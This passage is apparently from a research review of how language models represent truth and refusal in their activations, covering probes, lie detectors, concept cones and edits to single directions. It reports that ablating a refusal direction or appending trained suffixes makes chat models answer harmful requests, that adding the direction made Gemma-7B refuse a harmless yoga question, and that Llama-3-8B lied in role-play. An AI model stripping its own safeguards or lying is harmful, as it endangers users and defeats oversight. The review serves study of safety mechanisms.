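Marks and Tegmark also noticed that the axis separating true from false statements differs between kinds of statement. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the axis for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the axis for their negations. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in earlier layers and lined up in later ones. One possible explanation Marks and Tegmark gave is that the model also represents a feature like "close association", which connects Beijing with China. This feature would correlate positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones.

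Bürger and colleagues turned this into the two-vector model described earlier. They took statements on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version, and fitted two vectors to the activations of Llama-3-8B at layer 12. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both versions, while the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ reverses for negated statements.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly $t_G + t_P$. In a negated statement the truth signal is $\tau(t_G - t_P)$, so the probe's score there is

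$$(t_G + t_P)^\top\, \tau(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right).$$

If the two vectors are equally long, the score is zero whether or not the statement is true, and if $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels true statements false and false ones true. This explains why a probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained on affirmative statements did not work on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann, who had shown this failure, concluded that the probe had learned something other than truth.

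The same formula describes the rotation across layers. The two axes point in roughly opposite directions where $t_P$ is much longer than $t_G$, are perpendicular where the lengths match, and line up where $t_G$ is much longer. So the number of truth dimensions depends on the layer. Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. A count at a later layer might be closer to one.

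To check that two directions were enough, they subtracted each dataset's mean activation, then averaged its true and false statements separately. This removed most of the variation unrelated to truth. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the remaining variance. With affirmative and negated statements, the first two components explained more than 60% and nearly coincided with $t_G$ and $t_P$ (cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97). The same two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

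After the subtraction, each dataset's true and false averages are equal and opposite, so twelve datasets supply at most twelve independent vectors. If the variance were spread evenly over them, two components would explain 17% of it, compared with the 60% observed. Two directions clearly stand out, but they leave up to 40% of the variance unexplained.

The two directions miss some topic-specific information about truth. After Bürger and colleagues projected out both, a new direction could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics. Adding statements joined by "and" to the training data restored some generalization, which suggests further shared structure. Bürger and colleagues therefore claim only that truth has "at least" two dimensions. Under the rank rule for contexts, an edit that hides truth within every topic would need to remove more than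 two dimensions.

### What the second direction carries

Extra dimensions protect a signal only if they could replace the first one, and it isn't obvious that $t_P$ could. Its coordinate is $\tau p$, truth multiplied by polarity. This product is $+1$ both for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. The coordinate is therefore positive whenever the claim would be true without the "not", as Marks and Tegmark's "close association" feature would be.

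This suggests, but doesn't prove, that $t_P$ is an input to the truth judgment rather than a second copy of it. The model could first check whether Paris goes with France and then take the negation into account. It doesn't seem to use $t_P$ for some statements. In Llama-3-8B, true and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate only along $t_G$.

By itself, $t_G$ ranks a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time, over affirmative and negated statements together. Bürger and colleagues built their lie detector from $t_G$ and a second direction that encodes whether a statement is negated, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. This second direction differs from $t_P$ because it encodes $p$ rather than $\tau p$. The detector classified 93.9% of statements on new topics correctly, compared with 94.6% for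 logistic regression and 92.2% for the mass-mean direction.

In a further test, Llama-3-8B played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. On the 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly honest, the detector was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the mass-mean direction and 79% for logistic regression. The detector may have picked up the incentive to lie instead of the lie itself. It did classify as honest 82% of the honest replies given despite an incentive to lie, but there were only six such replies. $t_G$ also works better in some models than in others, and in Gemma-7B, using $t_P$ as well would have allowed much higher accuracy.

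The earlier interventions fit this picture. Averaging over equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$, so the difference in means is about $2t_G$. Adding that difference to a false affirmative statement moves it from $-t_G - t_P$ to $t_G - t_P$, where true negated statements lie. The second coordinate keeps its "false" value, yet the shift moved LLaMA-2-13B's output 85% of the way to "true". This suggests that the output depends mostly on the general direction, although the inference combines measurements on two different models.

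### Why training might produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* suggests why a model would keep a general truth signal. False statements tend to cluster together. In a corpus of news articles, annotators marked 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false. The chance that two mentions in the same article were both false was 0.09%, about twice what it would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict later text better by assigning higher probability to further falsehoods.

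The paper tests this on a very small transformer. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. With very many possible attributes, working out which case applies lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

$$-\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

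bits. That is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The network distinguishes true statements from false ones by adding terms that cancel when the statement is true. For a subject $x$, it adds the correct attribute $g(x)$ and subtracts $x$. For an attribute $y$, it adds the subject that $y$ belongs to and subtracts $y$. If all these terms have strength 1, they sum to zero when $y = g(x)$. When the attribute is wrong, none of the four terms cancel, and their sum has a squared length of 4. The network then normalizes the vector to a fixed length. Any component that is the same in every example, such as the one marking the token's position, therefore ends up larger after a true statement, which lets a linear probe distinguish true statements from false ones. The paper proves that no linear probe could do this without the normalization.

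During training, the network memorized the facts first, and the truth signal developed later and more slowly. Once the signal had developed, the network predicted the second attribute more confidently after a true statement than after a false one. So in this model, the truth signal affects behavior as well as being detectable with a probe.

Only one yes-or-no fact is worth inferring in this setting, and one direction is enough to represent it, which supports a general direction like $t_G$. But the training data contain no negation, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would need a second direction. It also treats the most frequent attribute as the true one and uses random falsehoods, whereas real falsehoods are often systematic.

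### True, false and unknown

A later study also found roughly two dimensions, but the second may have a different source. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that most probes classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. They added a third class of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They then trained separate probes to recognize true, false and neither for 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

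The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so truth did not lie along one axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad summarize this with the effective rank of the two directions, which measures how evenly they spread over independent dimensions. It averaged 1.93 for their probe and 1.73 for a support vector machine.

This method can rule out a single axis but can't find a third dimension, because two vectors have an effective rank of at most 2. A score of 1.93 doesn't require the directions to be almost perpendicular, since two directions 120 degrees apart also score 1.93 on the usual definition, which is based on the entropy of the singular values. Three equally distinct classes would produce that angle, with "true", "false" and "neither" at the corners of a triangle. The second dimension might then separate what the model knows from what it doesn't, without storing the truth value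 twice. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also suggests this, since a full probe improves most on a single axis in models that cannot produce many of the facts.

### Refusal stops when one direction goes

Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, then selected one direction based on how much removing or adding it changed refusal.

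They tested the models on 100 harmful requests and scored each reply in two ways. One score checked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The other used a separate model to judge whether the reply was unsafe. Neither score is enough alone, because one edited model began with a refusal phrase and then complied. Another, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, didn't refuse but explained that the Earth is round.

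Without the edit, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests. Ablating the direction greatly reduced refusals and led to unsafe replies. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma-7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". Together, these results suggest that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal under these conditions.

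A smaller experiment also supports this. Some strings of text stop a model from refusing when appended to a request. In Qwen-1.8B, one such string strongly suppressed activation along the refusal direction, while a random string of the same length did not. The experiment tested only one such string in one model, but the activation fell without any edit to the model.

The edit was less complete in some settings. On 159 requests from another test set, between 78% and 84% of replies from three edited Qwen models counted as successful evasions of refusal. For edited Llama-2 models with their default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, the figures were 22.6% for the 7B model and 4.4% for the 70B model. Without those instructions, they rose to 79.9% and 62.9%. Llama-2 therefore seems to have a way of refusing requests that survives the edit and that written instructions can trigger.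 The same instructions made little difference to the edited Qwen models. Refusal, like truth, may need more dimensions when measured across more contexts.

General ability hardly changed, and scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average. The main exceptions were Qwen-7B, which lost 6.3 points on grade-school mathematics and 2.0 on a broad test of knowledge, and Yi-34B, which had smaller losses.

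Scores did fall on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points, with an average loss of 3.2. Arditi and colleagues think the drop more likely reflects the questions than damage to truth tracking, because many of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, topics close to those that trigger refusal. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama-3-8B rejected the premise. A model that has become less willing to push back could do worse on such questions while still representing the facts correctly. The stable scores on tests of knowledge fit that explanation, but nobody probed the edited models for truth, so it remains a guess.

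### Reading truth and intervening on refusal

Bürger and colleagues did not test how editing their two-dimensional subspace changes a model's answers, and they list this as future work. Most of the contrast between truth and refusal disappears when both are measured in the same way. Both look multidimensional when researchers only read the activations, since Reblitz-Richardson found several effective dimensions in those where a reply begins. Both look narrow when researchers intervene, since editing one direction stops most refusals and editing another can nearly reverse a verdict on truth.

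The two interventions aren't equivalent, though, because Marks and Tegmark added a direction and did not delete one. Suppose a model stores truth as $(1,1)$ and falsehood as $(-1,-1)$, and bases its verdict on the sum of the two coordinates. Deleting the first coordinate leaves sums of $1$ and $-1$, and every verdict is still right. Adding 4 to the first coordinate of a false statement gives $(3,-1)$, whose sum is $2$, and the verdict flips. A large enough push along one direction can overrule a signal that deleting the same direction would leave usable. (As with the copied signals discussed earlier, deleting the direction $(1,1)$ would destroy it.)

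Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also intervened by adding directions. They shifted the activation just before the last part of a statement, such as the country a city is in, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. At the largest shift, the standardized effect was 0.439 for their own direction, 0.411 for the one from Bürger and colleagues' detector, and only 0.155 for the mass-mean direction, which Marks and Tegmark had found to be the most effective. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since Marks and Tegmark asked the model for a verdict on a finished statement, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how it would finish one. A direction's effect depends on which output the experimenter measures, so there may be no single number of dimensions for truth.

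*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, also notes that steering can show that a direction matters, but not that the whole signal has few dimensions. To count dimensions, it learns a rotation of the activation space, swaps $k$ of the rotated coordinates between a correct and an incorrect example, and checks whether the model's prediction flips. In five models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B, the effect was largest when $k$ was between 1 and 5, and in four of them swapping 32 coordinates worked less well. This test is closer to a fair comparison with refusal than any count based on probes, and it indicates that correctness depends on few dimensions, at least in the one layer tested.

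## Refusal and truth both found to have several directions, 2025

A difference in means gives one direction per comparison, so it can't reveal whether other directions would work as well. In 2025, two groups instead searched for directions by their effect on a model's output, one studying refusal and the other answers about truth. Both found several effective directions in the same model. In both studies, deleting a single direction was still enough to change most outputs, so finding several directions doesn't show that the behaviors are harder to remove than the earlier results suggested. Whether the extra directions offer any protection depends on how they combine.

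### Directions chosen for their effect on refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define a refusal direction by the effects of editing it. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely. Deleting it should make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing how it handles harmless ones. They used gradient descent to find a direction that keeps three matching penalties low. The first penalty is high if the model still refuses harmful requests after the deletion, the second if it still answers harmless requests after the addition, and the third if the deletion changes its answers to harmless requests.

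They tested seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Deleting the learned direction removed refusal about as well as deleting the difference in means. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate ranged across the models from 53.5% to 80.3% with the learned direction, and from 53.1% to 79.7% with the difference in means. But deleting the learned direction did less damage to scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell from 70.8 to 67.9 after deleting the learned direction, and to 63.3 after deleting the difference in means. The loss was 40% smaller on average across the models. So some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test probably came from the choice of direction rather than from removing refusal.

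To look for several directions at once, Wollschläger and colleagues introduced concept cones. Take $N$ orthogonal unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$. The cone consists of all their nonnegative combinations except zero:

$$\left\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. It contains $0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$ but not $0.6\,b_1 - 0.8\,b_2$, because a negative weight could make the effects of the two vectors oppose each other. Every direction in the cone should meet the requirements for a refusal direction, so the search applies the three penalties to the basis vectors and to random directions between them. To test a finished cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and deleted them one at a time.

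They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. There is no sharp limit, but the least effective directions in a cone get much worse as its dimension grows, and faster in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped so much beyond four dimensions that they used the four-dimensional cone for further tests.

In one of those tests, the researchers checked whether different directions in the cone have different effects. They drew several directions, deleted each separately, and kept the most successful reply to each request. For comparison, they deleted a single direction and randomly sampled the same number of replies. Using several directions worked better with few attempts, which suggests that deleting one direction works for some requests and deleting another works for others. The advantage disappeared with many attempts.

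A later multilingual study, *Minionese* (2026), fitted cones of one to five dimensions in three models and concluded that refusal across languages is "effectively one-dimensional". It fitted the cones to stored activations instead of searching for them by the effects of edits, so the two results don't directly conflict.

### Orthogonal directions can still interact

If $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal, deleting $v$ from an activation doesn't change that activation's projection on $r$. But later layers compute new vectors from the edited activation, and the deletion may change their components along $r$.

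Suppose the first coordinate records that a request is harmful and the second makes the model refuse. A harmful request starts as $(1,0)$. The next layer copies the first coordinate into the second, giving $(1,1)$, and the model refuses. If someone deletes the first coordinate before that layer, there is nothing to copy and the result is $(0,0)$. Deleting the second coordinate after the layer gives $(1,0)$. Both edits stop the refusal. The two directions are orthogonal, but they belong to one chain of computation.

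Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in practice. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means and found one. Deleting either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ the activation in a run with $v$ deleted. Two directions $r$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

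$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v).$$

In other words, deleting one direction does not change how strongly the activations express the other. The chain above fails this test because deleting the first coordinate also empties the second.

They added a penalty for violating the condition and found several refusal directions approximately independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each new direction tended to work less well than the ones before it, but all worked much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these directions together removed more refusals, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting the difference in means. Deleting several differences in means taken from different layers brought no such gain.

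The researchers also trained strings of text that, when appended to a request, suppress the first of these independent directions and push the model toward complying. The strings succeeded 36% of the time, similar to the success rate of deleting the direction. This suggests that they work by suppressing the direction, but the training also directly rewarded compliance, so they may have worked partly in other ways.

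### The same search applied to truth

Yu and colleagues adapted the method to simple factual statements about cities, chemical symbols and animal classes. They asked five Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models whether each statement was true, and blocked every reply except "Yes" and "No". They penalized a direction if adding it failed to turn "No" into "Yes" for a false statement, if deleting it failed to turn "Yes" into "No" for a true one, or if it changed the replies to unrelated instructions.

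The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after one direction was deleted. In the first column of results, that direction is the difference in means. Each of the other columns is an average over 64 directions drawn from a cone and deleted one at a time.

| Model | Difference in means | 2-dimensional cone | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
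| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Deleting one direction reversed between 98.6% and 100% of correct answers, about as complete an effect as any reported for refusal. Directions from five-dimensional cones reversed every answer in the two larger Qwen models but only 27.1% in the smallest Gemma model.

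Some of the low figures are probably due to a poor search rather than a limit of the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two-dimensional cone did worse than the four-dimensional one. Since every four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional ones, the search should have been able to find a better pair. The search also failed outright when Yu and colleagues tried it on the sentiment of film reviews. That failure slightly supports the results on truth, because it means the method doesn't produce a cone for every concept.

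### Truth, or the tendency to answer "Yes"

The experiment can't show whether the deleted directions carry truth, partly because Yu and colleagues deleted directions only on true statements. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when a score is above zero, and gives true statements a score of 1 and false ones −1. An edit that erases the distinction might give both kinds a score of −0.5. A different edit might subtract 2 from every score, giving true statements −1 and false ones −3. After either edit, the model answers "No" to every true statement. But after the second, it still distinguishes perfectly between true and false statements, and comparing the probability of "Yes" on both kinds would reveal this.

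Another problem is that "Yes" was always the right answer to a true statement, so a direction that makes the model affirm things in general would pass the same test. Reversing the instructions, so that the model must say "No" when a statement is true, would help distinguish the two. Deleting a direction for "Yes" should then leave the answer on true statements at "No", while deleting a direction for truth should change it to "Yes". Yu and colleagues also tried the words "true" and "false" and found no significant difference, but that result fits both explanations because "true" is also an affirmative answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the five models, that raise the probability of "true" and "yes" together and lower that of "false".

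When the researchers allowed any reply, the edited models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". The directions therefore affect more than two English words, but a general tendency to affirm or deny would also produce these answers. The penalty for side effects wouldn't rule out such a tendency, since it used tasks such as summarizing and rewriting, which seldom call for a yes or a no.

Where Yu and colleagues found the edit adds to the doubt. They searched between 60% and 75% of the way through the network, at the last token before the reply, because single directions worked best there. The model is already preparing its answer at that position. Marks and Tegmark had taken their directions from the end of the statement, before the model began to answer.

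In Gemma 2 9B, the first basis vector of each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, while the others had similarities of a few billionths. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so values that small suggest that the search forced these vectors to be orthogonal to the difference in means. Yu and colleagues, however, take the similarities as confirmation that the difference in means captures only one part of the truth subspace.

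If $\delta$ is the difference in means between true and false statements and $r$ is orthogonal to it, then

$$\delta - r r^\top \delta = \delta.$$

Deleting $r$ leaves the average difference between true and false statements unchanged, at least in the layer where the researchers measured it. So if deleting $r$ turns "Yes" into "No", it doesn't do so by erasing that difference. It may shift the answer for true and false statements alike, or interfere with a computation in another layer.

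### When several directions protect a behavior

If any one of several directions is enough to sustain a behavior, an edit has to disable all of them. But if the behavior needs every direction, disabling any one breaks it, so each additional direction gives an edit another way to break the behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace parts of a network's activity, calls these arrangements OR and AND circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) lists a third basic type, the ADDER, in which the inputs' contributions add up. The chain in the earlier example is a fourth possibility.

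| How the directions combine | Effect of adding one | Effect of deleting one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough (OR) | Starts the behavior | None |
| All are necessary (AND) | None | Stops the behavior |
| Contributions add up to a threshold | Starts it if large enough | Stops it if the rest fall short |
| One triggers the next (a chain) | Starts the behavior | Stops the behavior |

The search accepts a direction into a cone only if adding it starts the behavior and deleting it stops the behavior. Directions in an OR arrangement fail this requirement because deleting one doesn't stop the behavior, and directions in an AND arrangement fail it because adding one doesn't start the behavior. Cones are therefore evidence that the directions' contributions add up or that the directions form a chain. In either case, as in an AND arrangement, one well-chosen deletion is enough to remove the behavior.

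This also means the cone studies could not have found the kind of redundancy that protects a behavior. If a model had two refusal directions and either was enough, deleting one would change nothing, and the search would reject that direction. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with AND circuits. Restoring only one input has no effect, so a search that tests inputs one at a time discards that input as irrelevant and returns an incomplete circuit.

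Even a behavior that depends on a single number can have a cone of several dimensions. Suppose a model refuses when the projection of its activation on a unit vector $w$ exceeds a threshold, and a harmful request produces the activation $x = c\,w$. After the deletion of a direction $r$, the projection is

$$w^\top(x - r r^\top x) = c\left(1 - (r^\top w)^2\right).$$

The vector $w$ can be written as $\tfrac12(b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4)$, where the $b_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Each $b_i$ has a projection of ½ on $w$, so deleting it removes a quarter of the signal. Any other unit vector in their cone is a combination of the $b_i$ with nonnegative weights whose squares sum to 1. Those weights sum to at least 1, so the vector's projection on $w$ is at least ½ and deleting it removes at least a quarter of the signal. If the original signal was less than a third above the threshold, deleting any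 direction in this four-dimensional cone stops the refusal. The mechanism still has only one dimension, and deleting $w$ removes the whole signal.

With $N$ basis vectors arranged like this, ablating any one of them removes $1/N$ of the signal. The basis vectors, which lie at the edges of the cone, have the weakest effect, and that effect shrinks as the cone gains dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues saw both patterns. The dimension of a cone may therefore partly measure how close the model already is to changing its answer.

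Their independent directions are better evidence that refusal has several separate parts. In this example, deleting $w$ would also remove the activation's component along every $b_i$, whereas deleting the difference in means leaves the components along the independent directions. One number can't explain that result unless the difference in means is a poor estimate of $w$. The gains from deleting several independent directions together are consistent with their contributions adding up, and suggest that a larger edit can remove some refusals that a smaller one leaves behind. But the edits differ only in how much refusal remains, because deleting the difference in means alone already gave an attack success rate of 78.6% in the same model.

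Another kind of experiment gives some evidence of true redundancy. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) searched four models for the smallest set of network components that reproduces most of the effect of steering along a refusal direction. It then applied steering only through the components outside that set. In Mistral-3.2-Small and Qwen3-4B, these excluded components still produced 17.8% and 34.6% of the full effect, which suggests a weak backup. But the experiment tested components rather than directions, and it worked by adding a signal, so it doesn't show whether refusal would survive a deletion.

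Redundant directions don't always require a larger edit either. When two directions always carry copies of one signal, a single deletion removes both, as in the earlier example. Redundancy protects against a small edit when the directions vary separately, for example if some harmful requests activate only the first and others only the second. Refusal might work like this if different categories of request have distinct refusal directions, as Joad and colleagues later reported.

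### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

The best experimental evidence that a model can resist the removal of one direction comes from Abu Shairah and colleagues, who retrained models on extended refusals. After the removal, the retrained models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the originals refused about a fifth or fewer. The retrained models' refusal rates were similar under a second automatic judge, between 89.3% and 94.6%.

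Those rates count any reply that the judge labels safe. *INSEP* objects to this kind of measure in general, because a judge of harm also labels evasive or incoherent replies safe. That may slightly inflate the rates for the retrained Llama model, which produced some incoherent replies after the edit, but it can't explain a gap of more than 70 points.

A more serious problem is that the researchers compared each model retrained on extended refusals with the original model, but not with one retrained on short refusals to the same prompts. Some of the protection might therefore come from additional training in refusing, whatever form the refusals take. The retraining used 4,289 harmful prompts with extended refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions, and it had already raised the refusal rate of the two Qwen models from about 93% to 100% before the edit.

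Abu Shairah and colleagues also cite the distance between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts as evidence that refusal had spread out. As noted earlier, such a distance can't reveal a number of dimensions. The full figures give another reason to doubt it:

| Model | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Retrained, before | Retrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.25 | 47.46 | 75.02 | 64.98 |
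| Qwen2.5-3B | 100.88 | 66.99 | 79.59 | 71.94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 112.01 | 83.28 | 74.64 | 60.99 |

In the Llama model, the edit reduced the distance by 26% without retraining and 18% with it. The difference in refusal was much larger, with rates falling by 79 points without retraining and 7 points with it. The ordinary Llama model refused 20.7% of requests after the edit, but its distance (83.28) was still larger than that of the retrained model before the edit (74.64), which refused every request. This distance is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will refuse.

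Spreading refusal over more tokens doesn't necessarily give it more dimensions, and by itself shouldn't protect it much. The edit changes the weights, so it deletes the direction at every token position, including those in the middle of a long reply. It would miss refusal there if the model used a different direction from the one the attack estimated from the prompt alone. Even then, refusal could be one-dimensional at the point that determines whether the model refuses.

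Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, supplies a measure of dimension that the study of extended refusals lacks. For a matrix $M$ of activation differences with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure its strength along successive orthogonal directions, the stable rank is

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

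Two equally strong directions give a stable rank of 2. If one is twice as strong as the other, the stable rank is only 1.25.

Labunets argues that refusal is concentrated in few directions because refusals start with the same words. Training on a refusal pushes the activation toward the vector for its first token, so if every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", every example pushes in nearly the same direction. The matrix of first-token targets has a stable rank of $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency of the most common opening token. The stable rank is 1 if all refusals share an opening and 4 if four openings are equally common. In OLMo-2 1B, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank in the activations and made deleting the difference-in-means direction less effective.

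Extended refusals begin with an overview of the topic, such as a definition of email spoofing, so their openings probably vary too. This is a reason to think that the retraining increased the number of dimensions. But a higher stable rank may partly reflect which words the model is about to produce, and the dimensions that encode those words need not help it refuse. It is also possible that refusal gained no dimensions and the attack estimated the refusal direction badly.

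A model could also resist the edit by rebuilding refusal in later layers. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) notes that this self-repair would preserve more refusals without encoding refusal in more dimensions, and mentions a defense that trains models to do it.

Testing these explanations would require estimating the direction where the refusal begins, then deleting one, two and more directions and counting the refusals that remain. *INSEP* cites evidence that another defense, which redirects the activations that harmful requests produce, withstood the deletion of one standard direction but failed against an attack that deleted several. The *INSEP* benchmark includes both kinds of attack, but extended refusal is not among the six published defenses it compares.

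## Judging what is true and reporting it as separate steps, 2025

The bottleneck reply is that a model's judgment of truth may occupy many dimensions while its answer depends on only one or a few numbers. In 2025, experiments on refusal and on instructed lying gave this some support.

### One number between judgment and answer

Suppose that from some layer on, a model's verdict on a statement depends on the activation $h$ only through $s = w^\top h$, where $w$ is a direction. The verdict is "true" if $s$ is positive and "false" if it is negative. Either of two rank-one edits then controls the verdict:

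$$h' = h + (c - w^\top h)\,w \quad\text{gives}\quad w^\top h' = c,$$

$$h' = h - 2\,w w^\top h \quad\text{gives}\quad w^\top h' = -s.$$

The first edit fixes $s$ at a constant $c$, which is directional ablation when $c = 0$. The second reflects each activation across the plane where $s = 0$. Both leave every component orthogonal to $w$ unchanged and work however many dimensions went into computing $s$. The reflection loses no information, because applying it twice restores $h$.

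For example, suppose a model stores truth values for ten topics in ten coordinates. A statement on topic $i$ puts $+1$ in coordinate $i$ if it is true and $-1$ if it is false, and leaves the other coordinates at zero. By the rank rule for contexts, hiding the truth from linear readers within every topic requires deleting all ten dimensions. But suppose the verdict depends only on the sum of the coordinates. The edit can then target the single direction $w = (1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt{10}$. For a true statement on the first topic, it has these effects:

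| Edit | First coordinate | Each of the other nine | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | True |
| Delete $w$ | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | Undecided |
| Reflect along $w$ | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 | False |

For a false statement, all the signs are reversed. After the reflection, the model gives the wrong verdict on every statement in all ten topics, yet the original coordinate keeps the right sign and 80% of its size. A probe for a single topic would still be perfect. A probe trained on all topics before the edit might add up the coordinates, in which case it would now be wrong every time, but retraining would make it perfect again. Researchers therefore need to retrain their probes after an edit to find out whether it has erased knowledge.

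The edit can fail if a later layer also uses the ten coordinates in some other way, because the verdict then doesn't depend on $s$ alone.

### Every yes-or-no answer ends in one number

The reply is too easy in this form. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, by multiplying its final normalized activation $h$ by a vector $u$ for that token. Its preference between "Yes" and "No" is therefore

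$$(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})^\top h.$$

Every yes-or-no answer depends on this one number at the last step, whatever the topic. A reflection at that point would make the model answer factual questions falsely, but it would also swap "Yes" and "No" for every other question, so it would show nothing about how the model handles truth.

Other answers depend on other directions. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the choice between "Canberra" and "Sydney" depends on $u_{\text{Canberra}} - u_{\text{Sydney}}$, which doesn't help with a question about chemistry. If each question $q$ has its own final direction $w_q$, an edit that controls all the answers at this stage has to cover the span of all the $w_q$, whose dimension could be very large.

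So a bottleneck matters for honesty only if two conditions hold. First, the same direction must control the report across topics, wordings and answer formats, including under instructions that make "No" mean that a statement is true. Second, changing the report at the bottleneck must be possible without much wider damage. The truth cones of Yu and colleagues don't establish the first condition, because an affirmative word always stood for "true" in that work.

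### Harm at one token, refusal at another

The most detailed evidence that judgment and response are separate concerns refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Chat models like these receive a user's instruction inside a template, whose closing tokens mark where the reply begins. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. Activations at both positions can depend on the whole instruction.

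Without the closing tokens, the refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Part of the refusal therefore seems to form at tokens that contain nothing about the request.

To find out what each position encodes, the researchers tested harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" They checked whether each activation was closer in angle to the average for refused harmful instructions or to the average for accepted harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, the activations mostly grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model refused.

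A difference in means at each position gave one direction for harm and another for refusal. In Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. In Llama-3, adding the harm direction to harmless instructions caused refusals in up to 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction caused them in up to 100%. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models, so a stronger harm signal does not always lead to refusal.

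Both directions can cause refusal, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "No" is normally part of a refusal, but here it means that the instruction is harmless. Adding the harm direction to harmless instructions moved the reply from "No" toward "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harm direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

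The comparison is flawed because the researchers applied the two directions at different tokens. They added the harm direction only before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to every input token, including the closing tokens of the template. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from token position alone.

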